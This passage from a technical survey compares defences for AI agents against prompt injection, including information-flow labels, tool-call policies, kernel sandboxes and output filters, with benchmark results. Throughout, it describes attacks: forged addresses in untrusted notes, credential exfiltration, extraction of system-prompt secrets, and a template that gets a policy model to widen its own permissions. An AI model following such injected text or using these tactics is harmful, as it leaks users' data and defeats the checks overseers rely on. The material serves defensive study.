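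Stronger models lost less usefulness. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for groups of agents, putting CaMeL in every agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Most failures happened because the planner had settled on a program before seeing the data. In some, an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates instead, and the orchestrator's program used them without detecting the mismatch.

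None of these experiments used CaMeL's data policies, so a forged address could still pass through the data channel and receive the user's document. Multi-CaMeL keeps the labels needed to stop this, but Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks would fail with the policies on. Garby and colleagues' results for a single agent suggest that many could.

The design also assumes that each agent takes requests from only one other agent, which acts as its user. If agents share a memory or message one another freely, an instruction may pass through several of them, and it becomes unclear whose words a planner should trust.

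## Enforcing permissions and data flow outside the model

CaMeL's policy checks are one example of a broader approach, in which ordinary software checks every consequential action before it happens. An attacker may still influence what the model proposes, but the software decides whether to send an email or delete a file. Many systems that take this approach let the agent choose its steps as it goes, which CaMeL's fixed program prevents.

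### Permissions that drop when the agent reads

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to security principles from the 1970s. Under least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. A reference monitor is a component that must check every access against a policy, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify.

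Biba's integrity model, from 1977, covers what happens when a program reads something unreliable. The program drops to the trust level of the data it has read, and it can't then change anything at a higher level. For an agent, the rule looks like this:

$$\ell_{agent} = \min(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n), \qquad \text{allow action } a \text{ only if } \ell_{agent} \ge \ell_a$$

Here $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the trust levels of the texts the agent has read, and $\ell_a$ is the level that action $a$ requires. Suppose the user's request has level 2, the meeting notes have level 1 because an outsider can edit them, and sending email requires level 2. Once the agent opens the notes, its level drops to 1, so it can't send email to anyone.

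David C recommends a similar rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The outsider can only edit a page of notes, so after reading that page the assistant could only edit it too. This prevents the theft, but it also prevents the assistant from sending Bob his document. A practical system has to relax the rule without making the theft possible again.

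### Labels for trust and secrecy

At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES that gives every piece of data a two-part label. One part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, their labels combine much as CaMeL's do:

$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (t_1 \sqcup t_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

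The result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people on both lists of readers, $R_1$ and $R_2$, may receive it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES also labels the conversation. Because it can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model's output, it gives that output the combined label of everything in the context. Here is the calculation for an ordinary agent that reads the notes and then the budget draft.

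| Text added to the context | Its own label | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| The meeting notes | Untrusted, readable by user, Bob and outsider | Untrusted, readable by user, Bob and outsider |
| The budget draft | Trusted, readable by user and Bob | Untrusted, readable by user and Bob |

A developer can then apply two policies to each tool call. The trust policy requires consequential actions to come from a trusted context, and the secrecy policy allows data to go only to people listed as its readers. Emailing the draft to the outsider breaks both policies. Emailing it to Bob satisfies the secrecy policy but breaks the trust policy, because the assistant has read the notes.

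FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from its main model, as in Willison's two-model design. But it hides only the parts of a tool result that would make the context untrusted. For example, the model might still read an email's verified sender and date and use them to choose its next step.

To use hidden text, the agent can ask a quarantined model a question about it and restrict the form of the answer. FIDES can record that form in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from $n$ options at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a policy might let the agent act on such an answer even though it is untrusted, while free text stays hidden. For example, the agent could ask whether any of three emails requests a meeting, and create a calendar event only if the answer is yes.

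Bob's address would be free text from the notes. A developer could allow untrusted text in the body of an email but require a trusted recipient. The assistant could then send the draft only if it found Bob's address somewhere the outsider can't edit, such as the user's own contacts.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their corrected count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES when neither had policies. No attacks succeeded against either agent with policies. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without attacks.

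| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovered some of the tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked, but FIDES still completed only about 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, completing 68% of the travel tasks, because this stronger model was better at working with hidden values.

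The perfect security score is partly due to how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a developer protecting a real system has no such list of attacks. The score still has one advantage over those of trained models, because rewording an attack doesn't change the label on the text.

FIDES also leaves side channels open, since an observer might infer something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues consider a stricter guarantee impractical, because the agent could then take almost no publicly visible actions after reading a secret.

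### Rules for tool calls

Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, checks the name and arguments of each tool call and doesn't track where the data came from. Developers can therefore add it to an existing agent by intercepting its tool calls. Once the assistant knows Bob's address and the name of his document, a simplified policy could read:

```
allow open_file   when name = "meeting notes" or name = "budget draft"
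allow send_email  when to = "bob@example.com" and attachment = "budget draft"
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so the assistant can't open the salary file or write to the outsider. By default it returns an error message, and the assistant can carry on with the user's task.

Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model writes them. This policy model writes its first policy using only the user's request and the list of tools, before any untrusted text arrives. But the user never gave Bob's address or named the document, so a strict first policy could only let the assistant open the notes. The policy model then has to propose more rules after reading the notes, which contain the outsider's sentence.

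Ordinary software compares each proposed policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, an SMT solver, a program that tests logical formulas, checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. The solver can show that a new rule would let the assistant email a new address, but it can't determine whether the address is Bob's, so whoever approves the change has to check that.

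On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining task completion, and on another test suite, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi, He and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the policy model usually chose good rules, but the tests didn't check the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

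*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent: people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and injected text can loosen the rules during an update.

### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that both ran the agent and wrote the policies. They paired each of the first eight user tasks in three AgentDojo sets with every attack in the same set, and repeated the test three times.

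| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent blocked most of the attacks, but with it the agent failed two fifths of the tasks it had completed without Progent and made about 15 times as many calls to the model per task. The original tests found no such loss, possibly because GPT-4o writes better policies than a small model. No attack on the office tasks succeeded even without a defence, so those tasks add nothing to the security comparison.

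The adaptive attack used a single template, which presented the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, to get the policy model to add a rule for it. It succeeded less often than the standard attack, perhaps because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. That makes it a poor test of Progent's resistance to a skilled attacker. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try an automated search for better wording or an attack that used only permitted actions. They also have a commercial interest in the result, because they work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle.

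### Isolating tool results

An injected command stays in an ordinary agent's context and can influence every later step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on AgentDojo tasks that took four tool calls. Attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived with the first tool result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third, and never with the fourth.

AgentSys gives each tool result to a temporary worker agent with its own context. Before calling the tool, the main agent lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address. The worker extracts them and returns a small structured object, and the system then discards the worker's context. The main agent never receives the full text, but it can still decide what to do next after each result.

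Workers can call tools themselves. If a call could change something, another language model compares it with the user's request without reading any tool results. If that model rejects the call, a third model removes text that looks like instructions, and the worker tries again a limited number of times. These checks rely on the judgement of language models, so AgentSys only partly follows the principle that ordinary software should enforce the rules.

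With GPT-4o mini, AgentSys lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 0.8%. It completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent, but used about four times as many tokens. With isolation alone, without the extra models, the attack success rate was 2.2% and the agent completed 56.1% of ordinary tasks. In the same comparison, 7.2% of attacks succeeded against Progent. None succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 30.0% of the tasks.

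When an automated attacker revised its injections against AgentSys, the success rate rose only to 2.1%. Injected text can still reach the main agent through the returned fields, because a field meant for a name can contain a sentence. The main agent also accepts any valid JSON object, even if it doesn't match the requested fields. In the meeting-notes example, a worker could return the outsider's address in a valid object.

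### Limits on files and network traffic

Coding agents often run shell commands, which can do much more than a tool with a few named arguments. Developers can run such an agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can use and which outside addresses it can contact. The operating system's kernel can enforce these limits because programs must go through the kernel to open files and network connections.

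*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind called Argus. Argus works out permissions from the user's request, so an agent asked to summarize a report may read it but not delete it. It also adds a list of approved destinations, such as the site that distributes Python packages. The kernel pauses a risky operation until Argus approves it.

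Argus also tracks sensitive data between programs. Suppose an injected command makes the agent read a file of cloud credentials and pass the contents to an upload program. Argus marks the program that read the file, then marks the upload program when it receives the data. The general list of approved destinations doesn't apply to marked programs, so sending the credentials to an approved site would still trigger a closer check. If Argus rejects the upload, it stops the upload program and lets the agent continue with the task.

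Kashyap and colleagues ran 126 attack scenarios, five times each, and counted a scenario as a success for the attacker if any run succeeded.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Argus | False alarms on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

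With GPT-5.1, Argus stopped every attack in the group that tried to run the attacker's commands, but 80% of the attacks that used search results to steal information still succeeded. Starting an unexpected program is unusual at the kernel level, but a web request looks much the same whether the user or an attacker wanted it. Argus sends unclear cases to the language model GPT-4.1 mini, and most of the successful attacks were of a kind that depends on that model's judgement.

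Limits on outgoing traffic work only on traffic that passes through them. Argus covers programs on one Linux computer and can't track data through tools that run on another company's servers.

### Filtering the answer

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared how well nine configurations resisted direct prompt injection. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. An attacking model tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round and building on whatever had worked best.

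| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| No defence | Full disclosure in round 9 |
| Filters on the user's message | Near-complete leak in round 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | Near-complete leak in round 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | Near-complete leak in round 84 |
| A prompt that ranks system text above user text | Near-complete leak in round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's message | Near-complete leak in round 277 |
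| All defences except the output filter | Fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks |
| Output filter alone | No leaks detected in 500 rounds |
| All defences, including the output filter | No leaks detected in 500 rounds |

The output filter is application code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. In repeated tests, the two configurations that included it withstood 15,000 attacks without a detected leak. But the researchers measured leaks with the same method the filter uses, searching for exact text. If the model had encoded a secret, put spaces between its letters or paraphrased it, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. The tests therefore show only that the filter blocks exact copies, as it was designed to do.

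The combination without an output filter was among the failures, but its worst score was only 0.10. A single exposed secret would have scored 0.30, so the scoring never detected a whole secret.

A filter like this works well for an access token because the developer knows the exact characters to search for. It works much less well for an office assistant, since any sentence in a user's files could be private and the user may legitimately want to read it. A filter on the final answer also misses data that leaves through a tool call. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of prompts and having a separate service use the token on the model's behalf, so that the model has no credentials to leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and their paper recommends the company's product.

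### What the large companies deploy and recommend

Google combines model training and classifiers with fixed rules in software. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, which closes the route EchoLeak used. It also removes suspicious links from answers and asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. Gavish adds that a central policy engine controls these measures and limits how the assistant can combine tools. Google can update the engine's settings faster than it can retrain a model. Google doesn't report how many attacks each measure stops.

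Microsoft described a similar mixture in July 2025, including software that blocks known ways of sending data out through images. The later SearchLeak attack got past such a block. In December 2025, OpenAI advised users of its Atlas browser to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to check confirmation requests carefully.

Anthropic added a sandbox to its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. The sandbox restricts both file access and network connections, because an agent with an open network connection could upload any file it can read, and an agent that can change any file might remove its own network restrictions.

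Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" the same month. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted text.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should have a person supervising it or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for a leak, but Meta's third property also includes actions such as deleting a file or opening a window. The meeting-notes assistant has all three, so under Meta's rule it would need approval to send Bob his document.

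An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. One that reads strangers' web pages and can spend money might buy something for an attacker, even without access to private data. A planted memory could also bypass a limit that applies only within a session.

### Approvals and wrong labels

Nearly all these systems ask the user to decide when the software can't. That works best when requests are rare and the user can judge them. If an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 1,000 is malicious, the user will approve legitimate requests for about 50 days, on average, before a malicious one appears. By then they may well be approving everything without reading it. Costa et al. and Narisetty et al. both warn about this approval fatigue, but neither group measured it. The perfect result for human review in the Progent experiment came from careful reviewers, so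 it probably overstates how well a busy user would do.

Sandboxes can reduce the number of permission requests by allowing any action that stays within safe limits. Anthropic reported 84% fewer requests in its use of Claude Code's sandbox. The remaining requests should show the user facts that the software has checked, such as the exact recipient and file, because the agent's explanation may just repeat an attacker's forgery, as Choi and colleagues found.

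Labels can be wrong without the user knowing, as when the user pastes in a stranger's email and it counts as the user's own text. They can also be too broad. If a whole message is labelled untrusted, the assistant can't rely on the sender's address even when the mail server has verified it. Costa and colleagues suggest labelling such fields separately, but then someone has to decide, for every tool, which fields an outsider can write.

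Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. One missing label could let an injected command through every later check. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but the assistant would have to refuse more legitimate actions or ask the user about them.
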